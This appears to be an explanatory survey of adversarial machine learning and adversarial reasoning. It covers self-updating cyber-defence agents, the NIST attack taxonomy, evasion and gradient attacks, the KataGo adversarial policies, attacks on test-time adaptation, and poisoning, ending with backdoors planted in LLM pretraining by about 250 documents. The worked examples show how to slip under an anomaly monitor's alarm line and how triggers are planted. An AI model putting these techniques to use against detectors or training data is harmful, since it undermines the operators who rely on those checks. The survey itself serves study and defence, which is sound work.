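# Adversarial learning and adversarial reasoning: deceptive data and systems that learn during operations

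## Learning during operations and the two fields that study deception

Some machine-learning systems keep learning after release. A spam filter may retrain on the week's mail, a chatbot may adapt to its users, and a network defence may adjust to new traffic. This is learning during operations, which means changing a model, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) or a stored memory using data the system receives while in use. It is often necessary because conditions change, but it also gives whoever supplies the data some influence over the system. In a contested setting, that supplier may be an opponent.

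Two fields of research deal with opponents who use deception. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how machine-learning systems learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Adversarial reasoning, which grew out of military planning, intelligence analysis and game theory, consists of computational methods for inferring and anticipating an opponent's perceptions, intentions and actions, including deceptions.

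In *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, Alexander Kott (2018), a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, imagined a future battlefield crowded with networked sensors, vehicles and software agents, perhaps a million devices per square kilometre in a large city. Many would belong to the enemy or to civilians, and they would come from different makers with different settings. No agent could rely on what it had learned beforehand about how the others behave, so it would have to learn their behaviour during the operation, in real time and from a few observations, hardly any of them labelled. Some observations would mislead by accident, as when an unsuitable action happens to succeed. The enemy might have staged others, for instance by using malware on a friendly device to feed false information to its neighbours. Kott wrote that issues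 of "Adversarial Learning and Adversarial Reasoning" are of great importance in this setting.

He did not say how the two fields should be joined. His remark is one sentence, and its only citation is to work on adversarial learning. Later that year, in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, Kott (2018) cited separate work on each field and described adversarial reasoning as inferring the adversary's plans. Both papers describe a problem that Kott thought the AI of the time could not solve.

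Learning during operations is harder than ordinary retraining for two reasons. Jamming can cut the agent off from distant computers and human supervisors, so it may have to update itself alone. The agent also has few samples to learn from. Kott and Stump (2019) pointed out in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* that deep learning usually lets each sample influence the model only very slightly, and that an agent with few samples has to let each one count for more. They were concerned with efficiency, but this also makes the agent less secure, because anyone who stages a sample gains more influence over the model.

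### The learning loop and where an opponent can reach it

An agent of this kind repeatedly observes something, labels or scores it, stores the result, updates itself and acts, and each action affects what it observes next. A NATO research group that Kott chaired designed a cyber-defence agent along these lines. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (2018) lists its five functions: sensing and identifying the state of the world, planning, collaborating with other agents, executing actions, and learning. According to *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent* (2023), the agent recognises a problem by comparing what it currently senses with patterns it has learned, so a corrupted pattern changes what it recognises as a problem.

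Guarino, Komárková and Rowell worked out a deliberately simple case, AGENTX, in an appendix to *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018). AGENTX manages honeypots, which are decoy servers meant to draw attackers away from real ones. It observes alerts, log files, file changes and system load. It learns by reinforcement, meaning that it adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher numerical reward, and the reward is

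R = a × (honeypot events ÷ attacks on real servers) + b × (resources freed ÷ total resources) + c × (justified calls for help ÷ false alarms)

where a, b and c set the weight of each term, and the middle term turns negative when an action uses resources up.

The attacker supplies both numbers in the first fraction. An attacker who probed decoys and left the real servers alone for a while could raise the agent's reward for whatever it happened to be doing. Another weakness is that computing the last fraction requires knowing which calls for help were justified. The designers proposed a test network in which they generate all the ordinary traffic, so that any other traffic must come from the attacker. Nobody has that knowledge outside a test network. Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) reported in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* that operational data are almost always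 unlabelled and incomplete, and that the connections between hijacked machines and their controllers often look nearly identical to background traffic.

Storage and updating are harder to tamper with directly, but an opponent may not need to. In one decision scheme that Kott and colleagues describe, the agent first looks for a match among patterns learned before deployment. If it finds no confident match and has enough time and power, it turns to online learning, and the outcome of every accepted decision goes back into the learner. An opponent could therefore trigger online learning by showing the agent something unfamiliar.

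An enemy can also influence the last step, acting. The AICA design document warns against an agent that learns its requests to the command post are generally fruitless and stops making them. An enemy could teach the agent this by jamming the radio for long enough. This would put no false messages in the agent's records, since the enemy would only have changed which experiences the agent had.

### Models and updates: a network monitor

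In machine learning, a model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training uses data to set those numbers. A loss measures how badly the model's output fits the data, and a gradient step is a small change to the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Deployment means using the model on new data.

One example is a network monitor that keeps relearning what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when traffic departs from it. In the simplest version it has one parameter, m, its estimate of how many megabytes an office computer sends out in an hour. If the computer sends x megabytes, the loss is (x − m)². A gradient step moves m towards x by a fraction of the gap set by the step size, in this example a tenth. With m at 100, an hour of 120 megabytes moves the estimate to 102. The monitor raises an alarm whenever an hour's traffic exceeds m by more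 than 50 megabytes, and it learns only from hours that raise no alarm.

An intruder who copies files out at 200 megabytes an hour sets off the alarm. An hour at 140 megabytes doesn't, but it raises m to 104 and the alarm line from 150 to 154. If the monitor had to learn faster because it had few samples, closing half the gap each time, the same hour would raise the alarm line to 170.

The common alternative to anomaly detection is to match traffic against signatures of known attacks, which cannot catch a new attack. Anomaly detection can, though Kott and colleagues note that it tends to raise many false alarms. Normal traffic also changes as staff change jobs and new software arrives, so a monitor that stopped learning in January would be flagging innocent people by June. Drift of this sort, a real change in the data that no attacker caused, gives the operator a good reason to keep updating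 the monitor, but an attacker can also hide behind it.

The same arrangement exists in industry. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes attack detectors for industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its signals drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while the detector is learning, and the detector then misses the real attack.

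### How NIST classifies attacks

The NIST report sorts attacks on predictive systems by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

A model can be attacked at two stages, training and deployment. In the training stage, the model learns its parameters. Attacks at this stage are called poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or alters data or tampers with the model itself. In the deployment stage, the finished model makes predictions on new data. Attacks at this stage include evasion, which alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, and attempts to extract private information.

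Attacks can have different goals. An attack on availability denies other people timely and reliable use of the system, for example by provoking so many false alarms that the staff switch the monitor off. An attack on integrity makes the system produce the output the attacker wants, such as no alarm during a particular file transfer. An attack on privacy reveals information about the training data or the model. For systems that generate text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the output.

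The report lists six attacker capabilities. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at deployment or the source code, or may only be able to send queries and read the answers. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction on attackers who can supply examples but cannot choose their labels. This restriction is realistic for security work. For instance, people can submit malicious files to a shared malware database, but antivirus tools decide how to label them. Similarly, the intruder facing the network monitor can send traffic but cannot label it as normal.

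Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. The attacker knows everything about it in a white-box attack, little or nothing of its workings in a black-box attack, and something in between in a grey-box attack. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, and researchers use it mainly to test a system against the worst case.

### When training and deployment overlap

The division into stages suits a model that engineers train, test and then release unchanged, but it fits the network monitor badly. The monitor must check the hour of 140 megabytes and also learns from it, so that hour is both a deployment input and a training sample. The intruder wants the hour to pass without an alarm, which is evasion, and to shift next week's alarm line, which is poisoning.

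The real incidents in the NIST report show the same overlap. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down less than 24 hours later, after users had poisoned it through conversation. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted near-copies of a piece of ransomware through a popular virus-sharing platform, which caused the malware-analysis service VirusTotal to misclassify that ransomware family. Vassilev and colleagues class all three as poisoning, and therefore as training-stage attacks, but they also observe that the attackers in each case acted after the model's release and relied on it continuing to update.

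The scheme still formally applies if every update is treated as a brief training stage and every interval between updates as a brief deployment, but this hides how much easier the attacker's job has become. Poisoning a model before release usually requires some access to its developer's data, whereas here ordinary use is enough. The NIST report describes backdoors (behaviours planted by poisoning that appear only when a chosen trigger is present) as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and deployment inputs. Anyone who can send traffic past the monitor has some control over both. An attacker may also be able to watch how the system responds to one sample before choosing the next.

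Engineers usually validate a model before they release it, but a model that learns during operations will have changed a month later, so the defender loses that check. Kott and colleagues asked for agents that can defend themselves against poisoning in training and against deceptive inputs in deployment. For an agent that adapts to live data, as the same report recommends, these are largely the same task because the agent trains on the inputs it receives in deployment.

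### Adversarial reasoning

Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, define adversarial reasoning by three themes. The first is recognising the opponent's intent and plans from the available information. The second is discovering deception, because a capable opponent will conceal those plans and add deceptions. The third is forming one's own strategy while allowing for the opponent's countermoves.

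They argue that game theory alone is not enough. It can identify a best response, the action with the best outcome given what the other side is expected to do. But real commanders act on doctrine, habit and partial information, so the enemy may not take the course of action that would do the most harm in theory. The field therefore also draws on cognitive modelling, automated planning, control theory and machine learning.

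A system can handle the third theme fairly well and the second not at all. Kott and Ownby's example is CADET, a program that expands a commander's outline into a detailed brigade plan of up to 500 actions. For each action, it can add a likely enemy reaction and a counter to it. When one unit passes through another's lines, for example, CADET looks for enemy artillery within range, assumes it will fire and plans a response. Nine officers graded plans by CADET and by human staff without knowing which were which. On a ten-point scale, CADET averaged 4.2 and the staff 4.4, an insignificant difference. Yet nothing in CADET explicitly reasoned about deception or concealment, so it could not check whether the enemy had faked the information on which a plan was based.

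RAID, a later programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, treated deception as a central problem. One approach considered for it was to ask which of the competing explanations of the evidence would most benefit the enemy if one's own side believed it.

### Two questions about the same data

The two fields address different questions about the network monitor. Adversarial machine learning is concerned with how wrong the data can make the model. In the toy version, this can be calculated exactly. The largest hourly traffic that raises no alarm is m + 50 megabytes, and the monitor moves m a tenth of the way toward each hour's traffic, so m can rise by at most 5 megabytes an hour. This limit holds regardless of who sent the traffic or why, which is a great advantage because the defender rarely knows, but it also means that the limit applies to honest changes in traffic as well as attacks.

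In adversarial reasoning, the defender asks why the opponent is letting them see something. Answering requires an opponent model, a representation of what the opponent wants, believes and will do. Suppose one computer's traffic climbs for two weeks but always stays just under the alarm threshold. The size of each increase doesn't help the defender, because every increase is within bounds. But an intruder who has worked out where the threshold is has a strong reason to stay just below it, while an employee with a new project who has never heard of it does not.

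That inference can fail too. The intruder may know that the defender looks for traffic close to the line and behave differently, or may stage that pattern on one machine to draw attention from another. Kott and Ownby discussed programs that learn an enemy's patterns of movement in order to spot deception, and they listed as one challenge how to stop the enemy from using such a program to deceive its owner. Any model learned from an opponent's behaviour carries this risk, because the opponent supplies the data.

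## Evasion: inputs built to fool a model as it stands

The network monitor checks a single number, so an intruder can evade it only by sending less traffic. An attacker has more options against a model that combines thousands of numbers, because changes too small to notice one by one can add up.

Given an input x and a classifier f, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ that makes f(x + δ) differ from f(x). Researchers more often set a limit ε on the size of the change and look for the change within that limit that raises the model's loss the most. They usually measure size by the largest shift in any one feature, meaning any one number in the input. For small images the usual limit is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

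### A linear case

Suppose a detector multiplies each of 1,000 features by a weight, adds up the results and reports an attack when the total is above zero. Every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker's input scores +3. The attacker lowers each feature with a positive weight by 0.05 and raises each feature with a negative weight by the same amount. Each shift lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so all 1,000 together lower it by 5, to −2, and the detector reports nothing. Shifts of slightly more than 0.03 would have been enough.

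Random shifts of 0.05 would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.005 × √1000, or 0.16. A detector can therefore cope well with noise and still fail against an attacker. An attacker can move a linear score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and this sum tends to grow with the number of features. Real intruders have less freedom than the example allows, since they cannot shift every feature of their traffic at will and still get the files out.

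### How attackers find the change

A deep network is not linear, but it often behaves almost linearly over short distances. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input then plays the part of the weights, showing which way to push each feature. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples for neural networks in 2014, and Goodfellow and colleagues soon proposed the fast gradient-sign method, which needs only one gradient calculation:

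x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ loss)

The iterated version, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps. After each one, it recalculates the gradient and brings any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit. It usually finds stronger attacks because the gradient changes along the way.

Both methods need the model's gradients. An attacker who lacks them can compute an adversarial example on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. This works best when the two models' gradients point in similar directions. Transfer is much weaker against a well-defended target. *RobustBlack* (2024) found that using a robust substitute helped in tests on ImageNet photographs, but the best such attack fooled the strongest defended model only 12.5% of the time.

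An attacker can also query the target itself, changing the input slightly each time and using the changes in the returned score to estimate the gradient. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) point out two obstacles when the target keeps learning. Repeated queries from one user can easily set off an alert, and each query may change the model, so the attacker may be measuring a different model each time.

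### Adversarial training and its cost

The best-studied defence is to train the model on adversarial examples. Madry and colleagues' work of 2018 is the usual reference for its min-max form:

minimise over θ: the average of [ maximum over δ, with no feature moved by more than ε, of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the correct label. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which training usually approximates with projected gradient descent. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing parameters that keep the loss low under that attack.

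For the linear detector, the inner problem can be solved exactly. The worst attack moves the score by 5, so the detector is safe only on inputs that score more than 5 away from the decision threshold. Training can reduce this shift by shrinking weights, but a weakly informative feature is then worth using only if it improves detection more than it helps an attacker. The detector therefore drops some weak evidence that would have helped on ordinary inputs, which is one way that robustness can reduce accuracy.

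*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the downside of adversarial training in 186 image classifiers published between 2018 and 2024. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The last column compares each model with a normally trained model of the same or a similar design.

| Images and budget | Mean ordinary accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of ordinary accuracy |
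|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes), 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes), 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes), 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

About half of these comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Using only exact matches reduces the loss on CIFAR-100 to about 14 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the collection classifies 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, but only 75.28% under attack. The best normally trained model reaches 99.5% on ordinary images.

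Work from 2025 and 2026 reports modest gains in robustness and the same trade-off with accuracy on clean images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an addition to adversarial training that improved a small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under a combination of attacks by 4.99% but modestly lowered its accuracy on clean images.

Robust accuracy also depends on the size of the budget. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained with ten-step attacks had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at the smallest budget tested and 11.48% at the largest. On CIFAR-100 at the largest budget, robust accuracy was 4.13% with ten-step training and zero with a method that trains on one-step attacks and needs less computation. A model can overfit to the attack it trains on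 and resist little else, which *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) gives as the reason for testing with several attacks.

### Why defences fail against attackers who adapt

A gradient attack can fail because fooling inputs are rare, or because the defence has made the gradient useless even though fooling inputs still exist. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) reports that Athalye and colleagues identified the second problem and called it obfuscated gradients. Defences can cause it by including a step with no usable gradient, by adding randomness, or by making the gradient vanish or explode. An attacker can often get around the first kind of defence by calculating gradients through a smooth approximation of that step, and around randomness by averaging over many runs.

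*Keep It Real* (2025) shows that a defence can withstand one gradient attack and fail against another. The defence runs each image through a learned compressor before classifying it, in the hope of discarding the adversarial change. With one compressor, called Hyperprior, accuracy was 78.73% without an attack and 78.84% under a gradient attack with full access to the defence. An attack with less access cut accuracy to 48.76%. This was a reason to doubt the full-access result, since knowing more about a defence shouldn't make an attacker worse at beating it. An attack that took gradients from a network standing in for the compressor cut accuracy to 0.98%.

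A different compressor, designed to produce realistic images, resisted the attacks. The attack using its true gradients was the strongest or nearly the strongest, so its robustness did not come from hiding those gradients.

Researchers now routinely check for such warning signs of hidden gradients. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) checks for several: one-step attacks that beat iterated ones, black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, attacks that fail even with no limit on how much they change the input, and random searches that find adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Finding none of these signs makes hidden gradients less likely, but an untried attack could still succeed.

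The same caution applies to the defence proposed in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026), which is meant to mislead query attacks by distorting the returned scores in a consistent direction. The defence withstood two adaptive attacks. One relies on averaging, which removes random noise but not a consistent bias, so its failure was to be expected. The other is a more informative test because it estimates and exploits patterns in a defence. According to the paper, the evidence does not establish why the defence worked.

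Retraining the attacker is another way to adapt. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a small experiment on a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. A learned attacker succeeded 91.2% of the time. Adversarial training reduced this to 16.2% and lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 points. After further training, the attacker found a new weak point, which then accounted for most of its successes.

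### Beating superhuman Go programs

An attacker can also evade a model by taking legal actions in a shared environment that lead the model into situations it misjudges. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes such an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned the game by playing against itself. It searches ahead before each move, and its strength depends largely on the number of search steps, or visits. At 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players.

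The researchers trained an adversary by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo and having it learn only from its own moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, which gave it an unusually accurate version of what adversarial reasoning calls an opponent model.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule against premature passing, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against the patched program. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

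This cyclic adversary loses to human amateurs, and training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo searching 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against this version, and the adversary started winning again.

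Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In one defence, the attacker and defender took turns training for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research institute FAR.AI, adds a result at greater search depth.

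| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
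| KataGo December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| KataGo December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine-round defender | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine-round defender | New cyclic | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine-round defender | New cyclic | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
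| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The gift attack is a new trick that induces KataGo to give away two stones, then uses the rule against repeated positions to prevent the program from recapturing. The other successful attacks in the table are variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the programs did not apply what they learned from one to the next.

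The defences partly worked. Against the nine-round defender, the new cyclic attack worked well at 512 visits but hardly at all at 4,096. Training against a known attack also took little computing. But the defenders could not get ahead of the attackers, partly because finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them.

The rates do not form a clear trend, since the attackers trained for different lengths of time. The experiments also gave each attacker an advantage, because it could practise against an unchanging copy of the program. Tseng and colleagues suggest that one possible defence is to update the program while adversaries are still looking for an exploit.

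### When a fooled model trains on the result

An attacker can also exploit the way a model updates. Many systems that learn during operations have no correct labels to learn from, so they train on their own predictions or on whatever they have accepted as normal. An input that evades such a system can then become poisoned training data, because the system learns its wrong prediction as the correct label.

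Researchers have studied this most directly in test-time adaptation, where a model adjusts itself to unlabelled inputs as they arrive, usually in batches. Some methods change the model's parameters to make its predictions more confident. Many also recalculate batch normalisation, which rescales each internal signal using the average and spread of the current batch.

Batch normalisation is enough by itself to let one user's input affect another's. Suppose a batch has 20 images, 19 of them from honest users, and some internal signal averages zero across those 19. The attacker's image has a value of 40, which raises the batch average to 2. An honest user's image with a value of 1 is now below the average, so its signal is negative after rescaling instead of positive, even though the image itself hasn't changed.

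Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) exploited this effect in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. An attacker controlling 5% of a batch could make the model assign a chosen wrong label to someone else's unaltered image in more than 92% of attempts on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially degraded photographs. The attacker knew the model's current parameters and could read the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. Su and colleagues objected that such an attacker can tailor its inputs to that particular batch, so the result may overstate how far the attack corrupts the learning itself.

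The attacker knows the model's original parameters but not its current ones, and sees only its own inputs and the model's answers to them. It uses those answers to train a substitute that tracks the changing model. It then makes one of two kinds of poison. The first leaves the model uncertain among the wrong labels, which produces large updates when the model is adjusted to be more confident. The second makes the model confidently wrong, so the input gets past filters that discard uncertain cases.

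The damage depended heavily on how the model adapted. On CIFAR-10-C, a degraded version of CIFAR-10, a model that never adapted misclassified 43.81% of images. TENT, a simple method that makes predictions more confident, cut this to 19.72%, but under attack its error rose to 73.86%, far worse than not adapting. With CoTTA, which averages its parameters over time, error rose only from 16.46% to 18.34% under the worst attack in the same test. With EATA, which filters out uncertain inputs, error rose from 18.03% to 29.73% when the poisoned inputs were uncertain and to 45.20% when they were confident. The filter offered some protection until the attacker used inputs that the model misclassified with confidence.

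Even under attack, a model can make fewer errors by adapting than by staying fixed. On ImageNet-C, Su and colleagues' stronger attack poisoned part of the data TENT adapted on and raised its error from 63.49% to 78.03%, but the model that never adapted had an error of 82.08%.

An operator without labels cannot measure these errors directly, but may notice if the model starts giving one answer unusually often. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, designed an attack to avoid causing such a shift. It makes the model misclassify only inputs that carry a chosen trigger, such as a patch on an object in front of a camera, and keeps the other predictions close to their usual mix. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time. It resembles a backdoor, but the attacker does not alter the original training data. Instead, the attacker creates the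 behaviour by sending inputs during use, which must share a batch with the inputs that carry the trigger.

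## Poisoning: corrupting the data a model is trained on

Suppose an operator estimates the normal level of a sensor from a single batch of 100 readings. Ninety-nine readings are 10, and an attacker supplies the last one, 1,010. The mean is 20, twice the true level, but the median is still 10. The attacker can set the mean to any value T by reporting 100T − 990.

The median is much harder to move. The honest readings in this example are identical, so the attacker would need to supply half of all the readings to change it at all. Honest readings usually vary, and then false readings can shift the median a little. If 10 of the 100 readings are false and very high, the median is at about the 56th percentile of the honest ones. Collecting more data with the same share of false readings doesn't reduce this shift.

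### The attacker's problem and the learner's problem

Poisoning is a two-level optimisation. The attacker chooses the false data, and the learner then fits a model to everything:

choose P to maximise: loss of θ*(P) on the cases the attacker cares about

where θ*(P) is the θ that minimises: loss of θ on D and P together

D is the honest data, P is the poison and θ is the model's parameters. The learner's problem is nested inside the attacker's, whereas in adversarial training the attacker's problem is nested inside the defender's. The attacker therefore has to predict what parameters the learner will get from the data. This is easy when the learner only computes a mean, but for most models, testing a candidate P means training the model again.

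*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes a method that takes less computation to find how a poisoned point affects one kind of classifier, the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM separates two classes with a boundary that balances a wide margin between them against a penalty for each training point inside the margin or on the wrong side. Points well clear of the margin have no effect on the boundary. As long as the same points determine the boundary, it shifts smoothly when the attacker moves a poisoned point, so the attacker can calculate the effect of a small move directly.

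The attack copies an example from one class and gives it the other class's label. It trains the SVM with this point included and calculates which direction to move the point in to most increase the loss on a separate set of examples. It then moves the point a small step in that direction, updates the SVM and repeats until the increase in loss is negligible.

Biggio and colleagues tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In their example runs, adding one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, considerably more than a random wrong label did. The optimised image of a 7 labelled "1" had a straighter lower stroke and looked more like a 1, which might also make the false label harder to spot.

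The results varied a lot from run to run because the data sets were small. The attacker also knew the learning algorithm and the whole training set. Biggio and colleagues called knowledge of the training set generally unrealistic, but noted that an attacker could use similar data from the same source instead. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) points out that the same approach can be used against classifiers that retrain on data they collect in use.

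### What each kind of attack needs

Attackers with different aims put different cases into the outer problem. Take a detector that engineers train once on traffic labelled "attack" or "harmless".

An attacker who wants to make the detector useless tries to raise its loss on all traffic, as in the SVM experiment. The attacker needs a way to add training examples, usually with false labels, but needs no access after training. This is the easiest kind of poisoning to notice, since ordinary testing reveals the drop in accuracy.

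An intruder may care about only one case, such as a file transfer planned for next month. The intruder has to know roughly what that transfer will look like, but doesn't have to disguise it when it happens. The model's accuracy on everything else can stay the same, so a standard test won't reveal the poisoning.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker supplies examples and somebody else labels them correctly. The intruder could send harmless traffic whose features closely resemble those of the planned transfer. An analyst correctly labels it harmless, and the detector learns to treat similar traffic as harmless. The attacker usually needs to know how the model represents its inputs, or to have a good substitute model. "Clean-label" describes the attacker's access rather than the aim, so such an attack can also plant a backdoor.

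To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger with the desired output. Usually, the attacker must also get the trigger into an input once the model is in use. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed this second requirement by making one of their triggers ordinary text that the victim's own files were likely to contain.

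### A limit on learning from corrupted examples

Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that even the best possible learner can reach error e only if the corrupted share of its training data stays below e/(1 + e). For an error of 0.1, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

The proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. Suppose there are four types of traffic, A to D. A is always an attack and D is always harmless. Under rule 1, B is an attack and C is harmless, and rule 2 reverses this. Whichever of B and C is an attack makes up a tenth of all attacks, and the other makes up a tenth of harmless traffic.

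If rule 1 is true, 100 honest examples of attacks contain 90 of type A and 10 of type B. The adversary adds 10 of type C with the label "attack". If rule 2 is true, the honest examples contain 90 of type A and 10 of type C, and the adversary adds 10 of type B. In both cases the learner receives 90 of A, 10 of B and 10 of C. The adversary does the same with the harmless examples. With 10 false examples in every 110 (9.1%), the learner can only guess which rule is true. If it guesses wrong, it misclassifies at least a tenth of the attacks or a tenth of the harmless traffic.

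This is a worst case. The adversary knows the true rule, how the honest examples are distributed and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. It has a fixed probability of being able to corrupt each example, and when it can, it may invent the whole example. The learner has to succeed whichever rule is true and however the honest examples are distributed, with no trusted data to check against. A learner with even a few verified examples of type B could tell the two rules apart.

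No amount of extra data can overcome the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that the number of examples needed also rises as the corrupted share approaches the limit. That number includes the term e/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the corrupted share and the limit, so halving the gap quadruples the term.

Random labeling mistakes do much less harm than poisoning. If each label flips independently with a fixed probability below one half, many learning algorithms can still reach arbitrarily high accuracy with enough data, according to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025).

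The limit is reasonably close to what a learner can achieve. For the finite classes of rules that Kearns and Li studied, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements in a large sample reaches error e if the corrupted share is below e/4, or 2.5% when e is 10%. Finding that rule may take too long to be practical. Ordinary learners can do much worse. The poisoned image in the SVM experiment was about 1% of the training data.

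A learner that sees only one kind of example tolerates a far smaller share of corrupted data. The network monitor is in roughly this position because it learns only from traffic that raised no alarm. Kearns and Li showed that if the true rule is a list of conditions that must all hold, drawn from n yes-or-no features, the tolerable share is below e/(n − 1), where e is the allowed error. With 21 features and an allowed error of 0.1, the share must be below 0.5%.

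All these results concern error on natural data, the kind the model would normally receive. They largely don't cover backdoors, because the trigger may never occur in such data. A model can score perfectly by this measure and still produce the attacker's chosen output whenever the trigger appears.

### 250 documents in a training corpus

Large language models first learn from huge amounts of public web text in a stage called pretraining. Anyone can publish on the web, so anyone can try to poison this text. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%, but for a large model that is an impractical amount of text to control.

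Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough instead. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount. They trained each of these eight combinations of model size and text amount with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents in random positions, running each version three times, for a total of 72 models.

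Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

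In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues directly varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5% while continuing to train a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. This time the poison was meant to make the model switch from English to German at the trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen and hardly at all on their share of the data. Putting many poisoned samples in one batch made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs several successive updates to learn the behaviour.

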